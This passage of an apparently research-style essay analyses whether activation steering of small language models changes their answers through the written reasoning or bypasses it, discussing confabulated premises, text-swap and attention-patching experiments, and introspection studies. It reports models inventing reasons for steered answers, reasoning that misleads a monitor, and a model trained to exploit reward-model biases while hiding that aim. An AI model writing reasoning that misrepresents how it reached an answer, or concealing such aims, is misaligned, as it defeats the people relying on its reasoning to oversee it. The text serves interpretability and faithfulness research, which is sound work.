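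In real models too, the indirect and direct effects of steering can add up to more than the total effect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) analyses how steering changes the rate at which a model declines to answer. The intermediate steps in that study were the model's internal confidence and its rule for acting on confidence, not written text. Together, these steps accounted for 93.3% of the total effect, but the direct effect, which bypassed them, was about 38% as large as the total. The study attributes the excess to its nonlinear statistical model.

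### The argument from non-entailment

Cox and colleagues did not measure the two missing combinations, but they argue that steering changed the answer in some replies without acting through the written reasoning. If steering worked through the reasoning, they say, the reasoning should change to support the new answer. In the non-entailment replies (40 of the 200 in their consistency check), the premises stay true but the answer changes anyway.

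For some replies this is convincing. When Gemma 2 2B repeated that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected that statement, the text is very unlikely to have produced the answer, because an unsteered model given the same sentence would almost certainly accept the statement. In the notation above, Y(1, C(1)) is 1 and Y(0, C(1)) is very probably 0.

But it's much less clear what influence bypassed the written reasoning. Steering is still on when the model states its answer, so it may change the choice only at that point. Cox and colleagues concede that part of the effect may come from biasing the answer token directly, and that the non-entailment replies are consistent with either explanation.

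The randomised letters make a simple bias toward one letter unlikely. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found such a bias in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* when they built steering directions with fixed letters. In one test, models judged whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. The researchers then reassigned the letters and applied the same directions. Under all five new assignments, steering still favoured the letter that had originally stood for the target judgement, by 3.00 to 4.13 points on a log-likelihood scale. Its effect on the judgement itself ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, compared with 4.63 under the original lettering.

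Randomising the answer letters does not rule out the possibility that steering acts late, on the meaning of the answer. At the final token, a vector for "implausible" could make the model prefer whichever option means that the sentence is implausible, and so choose that option's letter. Wong and colleagues found that the letter becomes readable only just before the answer, which suggests that steering this late could still change it.

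Gao and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence that such a push can work. They tested judgements from Social Chemistry 101, the collection behind one of Cox and colleagues' tasks. On average across four models, steering followed the meaning of the answer under all five reassignments. Two of those models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are also in Cox and colleagues' study. The models wrote no reasoning, so the effect could not have come through the text. Gao and colleagues measured shifts in the scores of the options, which may be too small to change an answer, but the answer-token explanation is clearly plausible for this task.

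The answer also depends on where the reasoning is taken to end. In the non-entailment reply about the sports car, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote, "Therefore, the statement 'a sports car is the newest' is plausible", before choosing the letter. An unsteered model given everything before the letter would probably copy that conclusion, while one given only the premises probably would not reach it. The flip therefore acts through the written reasoning if the sentence beginning "Therefore" counts as reasoning, but around it if that sentence counts as part of the answer.

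### Why a supporting premise doesn't settle it

When the model confabulates, the false premise may lead it to the false answer. But steering could also produce the premise about Messi and the answer "plausible" independently, because it acts separately at each token.

Cox and colleagues use confabulation as evidence of what the steering direction represents. They argue that a direction that changes which premises the model writes must represent more than a preference for one answer token. That seems right, but it leaves open how the direction changes the answer.

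For a single confabulated reply, such as the one about Messi, there are four possibilities:

| Unsteered model reads the false premise | Steered model reads the true premise | Explanation of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Answer flips | Answer stays | The text carries it |
| Answer stays | Answer flips | Steering acts around the text |
| Answer flips | Answer flips | Either is enough |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The flip needs both |

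The reply looks the same in every row. A count of confabulations, however high, therefore cannot give the size of the text-carried effect.

### Removing and replacing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues removed or replaced the written reasoning for unsteered answers, which gives some idea of how much the text can affect the answer. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues take this as direct support for the premise that the answer usually exists before the reasoning.

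The result shows that the model seldom needs its written reasoning to reach the same answer. This is weaker than showing that the model has the answer before it writes the reasoning, because it may work out the answer only when it has to give it. Still, when the model doesn't need the reasoning, it must have a route from the question to the answer that doesn't use the text, and steering could act on that route.

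Both exceptions are on Sports Understanding, where removal changed 32% of answers for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 52% for Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma figure is strange. A probe could predict the model's sports answers from the colon with an AUC of 0.956, so the early activations contained plenty of information about them. Gemma also got 77.8% of the sports questions right when prompted to answer without reasoning. At that accuracy, at most about a quarter of the answers it gets right with reasoning could change without it.

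With 50 replies, the 95% interval for 52% runs from about 38% to 65%, so chance is not a good explanation, but the test's format may be. The worked examples in the prompt still contained full reasoning, and an ellipsis in its place may have confused this model. Cox and colleagues expected the worked examples to make the removal test easier than the ordinary no-reasoning prompt, but here they evidently did not. Some of the 52% may therefore reflect the effect of the ellipsis rather than a need for the missing text.

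For the replacement test, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 cut off any remark that revealed the conclusion, then edit the reasoning. This avoids the problem with the sports car. On Anachronisms, editing the text changed more than half of every model's answers, while removing it changed few.

These results are compatible because a model may not need the reasoning to answer an anachronism question but may still use it when it is there. Similarly, someone who knows a friend's phone number by heart can dial it without a card, but may still read from a card if given one, and will then dial a wrong number if the card is wrong.

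The replacement test comes close to measuring the effect of the written reasoning alone, because an unsteered model reads the misleading text. On Anachronisms, that text changed an average of 68% of answers, so a large effect through the text is possible. If steering makes a model write equally misleading reasoning, that reasoning could flip most of the answers even if steering didn't act directly on the final answer. On Social Chemistry, the average was only 18%. If steering flips many more answers than that, as it could well do at some coefficients, the text alone probably isn't responsible for most of them.

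However, GPT-5 made subtle edits to otherwise sound reasoning, whereas a steered model may write a blunt falsehood or garbled prose. Steered text could be more persuasive than the edited text, for instance because it repeats the false claim, or less persuasive because it makes little sense.

The replacement figures also need a better baseline. For Gemma 2 9B on sports, misleading reasoning changed 54% of answers, barely more than the 52% with no reasoning. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it changed 16%, half as many as the ellipsis did. In these two cases, we can't tell how much of the change came from following the wrong argument and how much from losing the right one. Rerunning the model with its original reasoning pasted back in would show how many answers change just from interrupting and restarting the reply.

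### Thinking switched on and off

Qwen3-4B allows another comparison because users can switch off its written reasoning. With reasoning off, any effect of steering on the decision to call a tool must be direct. Esakkiraja and colleagues measured flip rates in both modes.

| Steering of Qwen3-4B | Coefficient | Flips with thinking | Flips without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 16% / 38% / 62% | 14% / 18% / 29% |
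| Injection, BFCL | 4 / 8 / 12 | 11% / 32% / 53% | 9% / 18% / 27% |
| Suppression, BFCL | 4 / 8 / 12 | 6% / 12% / 26% | 5% / 12% / 20% |

For suppression on When2Call, the rates at the strongest setting were 49% with thinking and 18% without. The two modes are almost equally easy to steer at low strengths. As the strength increases, the gap widens a lot for injection but only slightly for suppression on BFCL.

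The 29% on When2Call may be the direct effect of steering, with the other 33 points coming from the written reasoning. This would fit the judges' finding that injection nearly always led the model to argue for the call. It would also help explain why thinking adds less to suppression on BFCL, since the model seldom invented support for declining a call.

But the extra steered tokens could explain the gap equally well. With thinking off, steering covered only the prompt and the reply. With thinking on, it also covered the reasoning, so the higher flip rate may reflect more steering, regardless of the reasoning's content. The cases that flipped had longer reasoning without steering, which is consistent with this explanation, although those decisions were probably harder too.

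The mode may also change how the model decides. A model that reasons at length has more chances to reconsider, and may give a different answer on a second run even without steering. Measuring the flip rate at a coefficient of 0 in each mode would show how much this matters. Steering only the prompt in both modes would remove the difference in how much steering each receives. If thinking still roughly doubled the flip rate, the written reasoning would be a much more likely cause.

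### Experiments that could separate the routes

One experiment would steer only the last prompt token, the colon that Cox and colleagues left unedited. Steering there would change something close to the early answer itself without editing the answer token. If the final answer flipped more often than under a control direction, that would show that the early signal has some influence on it.

Researchers have used similar interventions for other purposes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes steering a model only at the final prompt token to counter a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. It uses the layer and steering strength that most improved the correct option's score as the next token, so the method is tuned for an immediate answer. Cheng and colleagues likewise changed the next word by steering at one token. An answer that comes hundreds of tokens later is harder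 to change, because the model could easily recover the original answer from the unedited tokens of the question. If the answer failed to flip, the result would therefore be difficult to interpret.

If steering flips the answer, the edit could have acted in two ways. The model could attend directly to the edited colon when it writes the answer, or the edit could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. The experiment tests only whether the early signal matters, so researchers would still have to swap the reasoning texts to find out how it affects the answer.

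Another option, which Cox and colleagues propose for future work, is to stop steering just before the answer. If the flip rate fell to the level of the control directions, most of the flips must have depended on steering at the end. Researchers could also do the reverse, letting the model write its reasoning unsteered and then steering only the phrase that states the answer. This would directly measure how many flips late steering can produce.

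The closest published test on a harmless task is in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), where Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose between a sure sum and a gamble, such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. Without steering, the model nearly always took the option with the higher expected value, which in this example is the gamble (0.10 × $100 = $10). Adding a vector for fear made it more cautious. In most experiments they steered every token the model generated, but in a follow-up they steered only the reasoning, not the final answer.

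Restricting the steering in this way changed some details but did not reliably reduce the overall shift. In several of the money tasks, the two kinds of steering produced broadly similar choices. So for this model and these vectors, much of the effect did not require steering the answer token. Tak and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the influence passes through the reasoning. They also found that, with thinking off, steering changed little beyond the style of the reply on many tasks. The tool-calling results showed a similar difference between modes.

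I would be cautious about applying this to answer directions. Fear is a general state that gives a model something to write about, and it favours safe choices in every question. An answer direction may be closer to the answer and depend less on the written reasoning.

Stopping the steering before the answer has another weakness. After Tak and colleagues switched it off, the model's attention heads could still use the activations computed at the steered tokens, as well as the words themselves, so either could have influenced the model's choice.

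Researchers could remove this ambiguity by pasting only the words of the steered reasoning into an unsteered model and letting it process them afresh, which would give Y(0, C(1)). Pasting the original reasoning into a steered model would give Y(1, C(0)). They would need to cut off both texts before any statement of the conclusion. Under injection, for example, Qwen3-4B's reasoning about "Baby Shark" ended with the statement that the tool call would be to set the volume to 100, and a model that received that sentence could simply copy the answer from it.

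Cox and colleagues have generated the steered replies for their yes-or-no tasks, so half of this experiment would require only one short run per reply. The comparison should include reasoning written under the random control directions, because garbled text may change some answers regardless of its content. For the non-entailment replies, we should expect the unsteered model to return to the correct answer. For the confabulated replies, it could return to the correct answer or give the steered one, and the replacement test suggests that the result will differ between tasks.

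Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report such a swap. *Beyond a Single Direction*, a May 2026 study of refusals, found that holding the written reasoning fixed weakened the effect of steering.

Zaman and Srivastava estimated direct and text-carried effects in ordinary question answering, using hints in the prompt instead of steering. Their questions came from StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, which test general knowledge and reasoning. The direct effect was usually larger with a hint they call "Metadata", while the text-carried effect was generally larger with one called "Black Squares".

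For Qwen-3-32B, the text-carried effect of the "Metadata" hint was negative on both sets of questions, meaning that the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. Similarly, steering could push the model towards one answer while the written reasoning partly offsets that push. An ordinary flip rate would then understate the direct effect of steering, and only the swapped texts would reveal its full size.

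## Does a steered model invent reasons, or reason from altered beliefs?

In the reply about Messi, the steered model wrote that he is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows from that false premise. Swapping texts between steered and unsteered runs would show whether the premise affected the answer, but not why the model wrote the premise. Steering may have led the model to conclude that the sentence is plausible, and the model then made up a fact to support that conclusion. Or steering may have changed what the model recalls about Messi, and the model reasoned correctly from what it recalled.

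The difference matters for faithfulness. Someone monitoring the written reasoning would be wrong about Messi in both cases, but would be wrong about how the model reached its answer only if the model invented the fact. If steering changed the model's recall, the reasoning accurately describes a process that began with an error the researchers caused.

### The argument from matching errors

In the 2025 pilot on Gemma 2 9B, Cox considered the explanation that steering alters what the model recalls, and argued against it. Steering probably changes many things besides the answer, because directions for different features overlap in activation space. But random damage to the model's memory would not consistently lead to the answer that steering favours, so the changes would have to follow some pattern.

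When steering pushes the model toward "implausible", general scepticism would be enough to produce a supporting reason. A sceptical model might write that Messi does not exist or that no sport has free kicks, and any such denial makes the sentence implausible. When steering pushes toward "plausible", the false claim has to fit the rest of the sentence. For "LeBron James took a penalty kick" to be plausible, James must play soccer, or penalty kicks must belong to basketball, or both must belong to some other sport.

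Cox concluded that "intentional planning" in support of the answer was a more plausible explanation for that fit than a fixation on one sport. A fixation could produce the fit, much as Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge, related everything to the bridge. But the false premises in the pilot involved many different sports.

This is a good argument against general scepticism and against a fixation on one sport, but other kinds of altered belief remain possible. If the direction means something like "these things belong together", steering would produce a matching error in every sentence, and the sports would vary because each sentence is different.

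A toy calculation shows how. When the model fills in Messi's sport, let each sport's score be what the model recalls about him, plus a bonus m if the action in the question belongs to that sport:

score(sport) = recall(athlete, sport) + m × match(action, sport)

The probability of each sport is proportional to e^score. Suppose recall gives soccer a score of 6 and gives basketball and hockey 0. The sentence mentions a free throw, so only basketball gets the bonus m. With m = 0, basketball has a probability of 0.2%. If steering raises m to 8, the probability rises to 88%. If the sentence had mentioned a power play instead, the same m would have given hockey 88%. No part of this calculation represents or predicts a verdict.

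The pilot's three printed confabulations fit this account well. In each, the model stated the athlete's sport correctly and then assigned the action to that sport. It wrote that Sean Couturier plays hockey and that "Maradona'd" describes a skilful hockey move. It wrote that Adam Thielen plays football and that getting on base is common in football. The reply about De'Aaron Fox has the same form. The model only had to make its next statement agree with the sport it had just named. In the Messi reply, the false statement came first, but the free throw was already in the question.

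Steered answers to logic questions are harder to explain by altered recall, because the prompt supplies all the facts. Qwen 2.5 1.5B restated that Mel finished above Ada and then inferred the reverse, and a changed memory of a golfer could not have caused that. Steering might have pushed the model toward accepting that a statement fits its context, or toward the conclusion itself.

The printed replies also show little sign of general scepticism. All six confabulations, counting Messi, came from steering toward "yes". In the three printed flips toward "no", the models stated true premises but ignored them or garbled their meaning. None denied that a person or an action exists. Nine replies are far too few to estimate a rate, but Cox and colleagues plot the categories separately for each steering direction, so they could check whether the asymmetry holds in the full data.

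In the sports task, "these things belong together" is very close to the answer, since a sentence is plausible when the athlete and the action belong to the same sport. If a reader who had never heard of Messi were told that a sentence about him shooting a free throw is plausible, she would infer that he plays basketball. She starts from the conclusion, but she believes the premise and isn't making anything up. A steered model could be in a similar position, which neither of the original explanations describes very well.

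### Translating the direction into words

One way to find out what the direction represents is to project it onto the model's vocabulary. At the last layer, a model computes a score for every possible next token by multiplying the residual stream by a fixed matrix, which has one row for each token. Researchers can multiply any other vector by the same matrix. For the answer direction w and a token with row u, the score is

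score = u · w

With the earlier invented direction w = (3, −4) and invented rows of (2, −1) for "fits", (1, 1) for "table" and (−1, 2) for "wrong", the scores are 10, −1 and −11, so "fits" comes first. For the opposite direction, −w, every score changes sign and "wrong" comes first.

Cox and colleagues did this for all five models and four tasks, in both directions. Each time, they list the five highest-scoring tokens that contain only letters. The results are very uneven, as this selection shows.

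| Task and answer | A fairly readable list | A mostly unreadable list |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms, "yes" | impossible, imposs, Impossible, Madness, inel (Qwen 2.5 3B) | alic, fold, atatype, abouts, unami (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
| Social Chemistry, "yes" | favorably, blessed, favourably, benign, harmless (Gemma 2 9B) | andatory, estar, readcr, fflush, rippling (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
| Logical Deduction, "no" | contradictory, contrad, oppos, conflicting, contrary (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | vespa, financial, pinulongan, rungsseite, springfox (Gemma 2 2B) |
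| Sports Understanding, "no" | exclusive, cannot, incompatible, instead, adoras (Qwen 2.5 7B) | Vidite, marriage, unlikely, schools, merger (Gemma 2 2B) |
| Sports Understanding, "yes" | positives, positive, positive, Positive, ozy (Qwen 2.5 3B) | vorschaubild, desmotivaciones, kaarangay, miniaturka, llavero (Gemma 2 9B) |

For sports, the words at the "no" end suggest a mismatch between two things in four of the five models ("incompatible", "dichotomy", "whereas"). This is roughly what we would expect if the direction ran from "these don't go together" to "these do". The "yes" end, which matters for the Messi reply, is nearly all fragments. The "no" end still helps interpret that reply, because adding w lowers the score of "incompatible" by as much as subtracting w would raise it. Steering toward "plausible" may work mainly by suppressing the sense that something doesn't fit.

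None of the ten sports lists contains the name of a sport, which is further evidence against a fixation on one. The closest things to sports terms, "Hotspur", "leyball" and the German word for high jumping, appear under other tasks, where they are irrelevant. "Smartphone" appears at the "no anachronism" end for Qwen 2.5 7B, although a smartphone is a typical anachronism. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so some will score highly by chance.

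Some of the apt words could also be there by chance. "Impossible" appears for three of the five models on Anachronisms, which can hardly be chance, but a single "unlikely" between "marriage" and "schools" is weaker evidence. Projecting random directions in the same way would show how often a list of five words looks meaningful to a reader who knows the task.

The fragments may also be the fault of the method, which is called the logit lens when applied at intermediate layers. It assumes that a vector means the same thing there as at the last layer. Anthropic researchers explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that this is a reasonable approximation late in the model but a poor one earlier. They insert a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at the chosen layer alters the final-layer vector, averaged over a thousand prompts:

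score = u · Jw

The logit lens is the special case in which the correction J leaves every vector unchanged. One model was trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its replies and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's ordinary replies, the corrected lens returned the words "reward" and "bias", while the logit lens returned neither. Applying the correction to the sports direction might turn some of its fragments into words.

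### A more guarded interpretation

In the pilot, Cox suggested that the model may have learned that convincing, consistent reasoning is rewarded even when it is inaccurate. More computation during reasoning might strengthen this habit, particularly on subjective tasks. Cox noted in a footnote that this explanation may anthropomorphise the model too much.

Cox and colleagues claim less in the 2026 paper. They conclude that the direction exists before the written reasoning and has a meaning relevant to the answer, and that changing it influences the answer. They take no position on whether steering edits a mechanism for committing to an answer in advance. They cite the vocabulary lists to support their view that the direction represents a general concept, and they no longer infer intentional planning from confabulation.

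This retreat seems right, though the paper still describes the false premises as selected to support the steered conclusion. The model also makes a kind of selection in the toy calculation, where it picks the sport that fits the question, whether or not that sport supports a verdict. If the direction does represent plausibility, steering changes something like a belief about the sentence, which brings the 2026 interpretation closer to the explanation Cox rejected in 2025.

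### Asking which sport Messi plays

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by steering the model exactly as before but asking which sport Messi plays, instead of asking for a verdict on the sentence about the free throw. They would ask the question once on its own and once after showing the model the sentence.

| What steering does | Answer to the question alone | Answer after the free-throw sentence |
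|---|---|---|
| Changes the stored fact about Messi | Basketball | Basketball |
| Makes things seem to belong together | Soccer | Basketball |
| Supplies a verdict that the model then defends | Soccer | Probably soccer, as there is no verdict to defend |

"Soccer" seems the more likely answer to the question alone, since a vector used for every sentence is unlikely to contain the specific error that Messi plays basketball. The second version is therefore more informative. If the model answers "basketball" there, it has formed a false belief to fit the context, without needing to justify an answer. The model might still have reached a verdict, though, since it could judge the sentence without being asked.

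For replies like the one about De'Aaron Fox, researchers would have to ask the model which sport bicycle kicks belong to. They should compare the probabilities of the candidate sports as well as the word the model writes, because steering might make the correct sport less probable without changing the answer. They would also need to ask the same question while steering with the random control directions. Cox and colleagues do not report such a test, but it would require generating only a few words per question.

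The model's direct answer might still not show what it relies on when it reasons. The Anthropic researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Changing a representation can alter one use of a fact and leave another intact, so if the model answered "soccer" to a direct question, that would be evidence against altered recall but wouldn't rule it out.

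### Evidence that models can do both

Other swaps by the same researchers, which supplied no conclusion for the model to defend, show that altering an internal concept can lead to sensible reasoning from a false starting point. They gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model. Its answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, such swaps led Sonnet 4.5 to the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time.

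Another swap shows the model choosing words to suit an ending it has not yet written. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude planned to rhyme with "fight" and ended the couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word with "light", Claude wrote "morning light", so the adjective before the rhyme changed too. A model that invents support for a verdict would do something similar over a longer stretch of text.

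These experiments recorded the next word or a short completion rather than a written argument, and Claude is much more capable than Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5. The experiments make both explanations of the Messi reply more credible but don't favour either.

A third experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether Claude would support an answer it had not chosen. Researchers found out which of two outcomes it preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then began its reply with the other one. In 88% of cases, Claude went on to argue for that other outcome. Its activations still showed an objection, with "BUT" prominent in the corrected lens.

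When the forced beginning was a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, Claude argued for it in only 3% of cases and otherwise almost always corrected itself or stopped. So Claude readily gives reasons for a preference but seldom for a plain mistake. If small models were similar, a verdict alone would rarely make them write that Messi plays basketball, so steering must have changed more than the verdict. That similarity is uncertain, though, because the small models often followed GPT-5's misleading reasoning on Anachronisms. A verdict inside the activations may also be harder for a model to reject than one in the text.

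### Can the model tell us?

Another Anthropic experiment suggests that if we ask a steered model whether it made up its premise, its reply could be misleading. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When they then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally said it was an accident.

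Next, the researchers added a vector for "bread" to the activations at tokens before the forced word. They had obtained the vector by recording activations when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. Claude then claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one case it recognised that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. Adding the vector only after the forced word had no similar effect, so Claude's claim depended on its activations before that word.

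In this case, Claude's internal state was altered and Claude also invented a reason. Its claim to have meant "bread" fits its activations, which did contain the concept beforehand. But its explanation was false, since the concept was there only because the researchers had added it. This case is only loosely similar to the Messi reply, because Claude gave its reasons after the word, while the steered model gave its reasons before the answer.

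Models are also poor at identifying what has been added to their activations. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept in about 20% of trials, even with the best layer and strength. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly but not reliably identify its content. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A steered model might likewise detect that something was wrong and still give a false account of why it had written about basketball, so asking it about Messi is more useful than asking it for its reasons.

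## Do these interventions show how the model reasons when left alone?

Steering can show that a model's internal answer is able to shape its written reasoning. Showing that it ordinarily does so requires separate evidence, because even a complete explanation of why the steered model wrote about basketball would only describe the model under steering.

The strength of the steering makes it harder to infer from these results how the model reasons when left alone. A coefficient of 1 moves the average "no" activation to the average "yes" activation. Cox and colleagues increased the coefficient in steps of 2, so their weakest steering overshoots the "yes" average by the full distance between the two. Esakkiraja and colleagues started at 4. An unsteered model may seldom reach such states. However, both groups measured this distance just before the reasoning began, and activations at later tokens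 may naturally vary either more or less along the same direction.

### Removing the direction instead of reversing it

Both groups pushed the model toward the opposite decision. Even the "suppression" of tool calls subtracts a multiple of the steering vector, which takes the model past the average "no tool" state instead of leaving it without a preference. To remove the signal, researchers would subtract only as much of the direction as the activation contains:

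x′ = x − (x · ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ = w / ‖w‖

In the earlier invented example, w was (3, −4) and a question that the model answered "no" had the activation (4, 5). The activation's component along w is −1.6, compared with an average of −3 for "no" and 2 for "yes". Steering with a coefficient of 8 raises the component to 38.4. Removing the component sets it to 0 and gives the activation (4.96, 3.72). The midpoint between the two averages is −0.5, so 0 is slightly on the "yes" side. A careful experimenter would therefore set the component to −0.5 instead.

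Researchers can test whether the model needs the signal by removing it, whereas reversing it only tests whether the signal is enough to change the answer. If removing the signal at the end of the prompt caused the model to make more mistakes, or to stop writing one-sided arguments for its usual answer, that would be good evidence that the early signal normally contributes. If nothing changed, the model might not use the signal, or it might have recovered the same information from other tokens. Removing the direction throughout the reply would make recovery harder, but it could also prevent the model from reaching any verdict at the end, since the direction probably represents something general, such as plausibility.

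Whichever edit researchers choose, the model may respond by working differently, and one recent study set out to measure this.

### Altering a step in a sum

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) altered the written steps of GPT-OSS 20B, the reasoning model that resisted Cox and colleagues' steering. The task was to add two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the reasoning splits the second number into 400, 30 and 5, then continues "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546." The researchers generated 256 such texts, based on the model's usual replies, each with different numbers.

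The researchers then changed a number in one step of the model's written reasoning and recorded what it wrote next. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that relies on the written step should write 641. Across five kinds of step, the model wrote the number that followed from the edit 39.3% of the time on average. When it only had to restate the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

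Kang and colleagues conclude that, in at least half of those cases, the model had determined its answer independently of the written reasoning. This conclusion is too strong, because the text still contained the unaltered step "541 + 5", from which the model could have recomputed 546.

In a follow-up in the appendix, the researchers altered the intermediate sum 511, which appears twice in the text, once as a result and once as the start of the next step. Altering the first copy changed the next sum as predicted in 9.4% of cases, and altering the second did so in 21.1%. Altering both did so every time, although this left a false equation, 111 + 400 = 611, in the text. Similarly, the reply to the user never changed when the researchers altered only the last statement of the sum, but it changed in 99.2% of cases when they altered the last two.

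So the model relies on the written numbers when they agree with each other. When they disagree, it mostly writes the original number, which Kang and colleagues think it calculates from the two numbers in the question. In most cases, the model assigned some probability to both the original and the altered result, so the same step was partly in use and partly redundant.

In a second experiment, the researchers let the model continue freely after the edit. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

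| What the model did after the edit | Human labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues count correcting or following the error as reasoning, and the other two responses as justifying an answer the model already had. In one example of justification, an edit changed 252 + 175 to "252 + 500", and the model continued with "− 325", which brought the total back to the correct sum. In another, the model's written steps reached 601, but it then gave 901, the correct sum of 148 and 753.

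These replies resemble the steered ones. Subtracting 325 resembles confabulation because the model adds a step to reach a particular answer, though the step is valid arithmetic. Jumping from 601 to 901 resembles non-entailment. But here the researchers altered the text and the model kept its correct answer, whereas steering alters the activations and produces a wrong one. The similarity suggests that models can fit their written reasoning to an answer without a steering vector, at least when the text contains an error.

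The human percentages are rough because the 60 continuations come from only five sums, each with 12 edits. Claude agreed with the human labels on 57 of the 60, but only after the researchers had adjusted its instructions using the same 60 cases.

The open corrections are also ambiguous. In a typical one, the model writes "112 + 100 = 812? Wait" and redoes the addition. It may have checked that step or detected that 812 would not lead to the sum it already expected. Kang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also point out that these continuations show how the model behaves after an edit, which may differ from how it produced the original reasoning.

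### Does the edit change the process it measures?

Kang and colleagues intervened at different layers to find out what the model does with an altered number. They looked mainly at the step that adds the tens, such as 511 + 30. They left the text unchanged and replaced the number's activation at one layer with the activation from another sum, in which the altered number was correct.

Replacing the activation in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 19, usually produced the altered result. Earlier or later replacements mostly did not change the result. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and mark the number as unreliable. Replacing the activation in the middle layers would insert one without that mark, while doing so in the late layers would come after the next number was determined.

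The researchers then tested whether the model responds to the inconsistency by drawing on different parts of the text. An attention pattern records how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token. They saved the patterns from 20 other, unedited sums and forced the model to use them while it processed an edited sum. As a control, they did the same with patterns from 20 edited sums.

| Attention while the model processes the edited step | Altered result |
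|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Forced to match unedited sums | 73.3% |
| Forced to match edited sums | 14.7% |

The control matters because forcing any attention pattern from one sum onto another could disrupt the model. Patterns from edited sums had no such effect, so the increase to 73.3% very probably reflects how attention differs when the text is consistent. Kang and colleagues conclude that a written step may affect the answer in an ordinary run but stop affecting it once a researcher alters the step. If so, an experiment that only edits text would underestimate how much the model relies on its reasoning.

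This is convincing for the step that adds the tens, but 73.3% doesn't measure how much the model relies on the text without intervention. Forcing the attention is itself an intervention, and it stops the model from attending to the sources it would normally use to catch an error. At the step that restates the sum, the model followed the edit less often under both kinds of forced pattern than when its attention was free. The main result also depends on the prompt. With two other prompts, and with a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, most steps depended on the altered number either nearly always or hardly ever.

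It may also be misleading to say that an edit changes the mechanism. The model could have a single procedure that copies a number if the text is consistent and recalculates it otherwise. It would then follow the same procedure with or without an edit, but the edit would show the researcher only the part that handles errors.

Kang and colleagues also tried to make the model trust the altered number by subtracting a vector associated with backtracking, which they took to represent doubt. This raised the rate of altered results from 21.1% to 56.6%. Adding the vector lowered the rate, and random vectors of similar size made no meaningful difference. They consider the finding inconclusive because the average difference between edited and unedited activations was barely aligned with the doubt vector. Still, it shows that adding a vector can have a specific effect in GPT-OSS 20B, even though steering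 the model's answers failed.

### From edited text to steered activations

The result does not apply directly to steering. An altered number contradicts other numbers in the text, which the model can detect. Steering leaves the prompt's text unchanged. When the steered model writes that Messi is a basketball player, it produces the false sentence itself, and continued steering may keep it from treating the sentence as an error. We might therefore expect fewer open corrections than Kang and colleagues found. However, steering still creates a conflict in Cox and colleagues' experiments, because the activations in the prompt still encode the original answer.

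Text edits probably understate the importance of the written reasoning, because the model doesn't follow the altered step. Steering could instead overstate the importance of the early answer. Kang and colleagues cite Makelov and others, who found that changing a representation the model doesn't normally use can activate a dormant pathway and alter the output. They also cite studies in which models compensated for damage to one component by using others. Steering might trigger either response, so a flip rate could overestimate or underestimate the early answer's usual influence.

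Researchers could adapt the attention experiment to test whether steering works by changing what the model attends to. They would steer the model on a fixed text while forcing it to use the attention patterns from an unsteered run on the same text. If the answer still flipped, the steering would not depend on changes in attention. If the answer no longer flipped, the steering probably would depend on them. The text would have to stay fixed because attention patterns refer to particular tokens, so this experiment could explain a changed answer but not a changed argument.

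### Evidence from runs without steering

Researchers can also look, without changing the activations, for signs that an early answer influences the reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and others traced how features inside a model influence one another, and they describe a case where the model works backward from an answer the user has suggested. Cox and colleagues summarise this as the model deriving its answer directly from the prompt and not from the intermediate reasoning.

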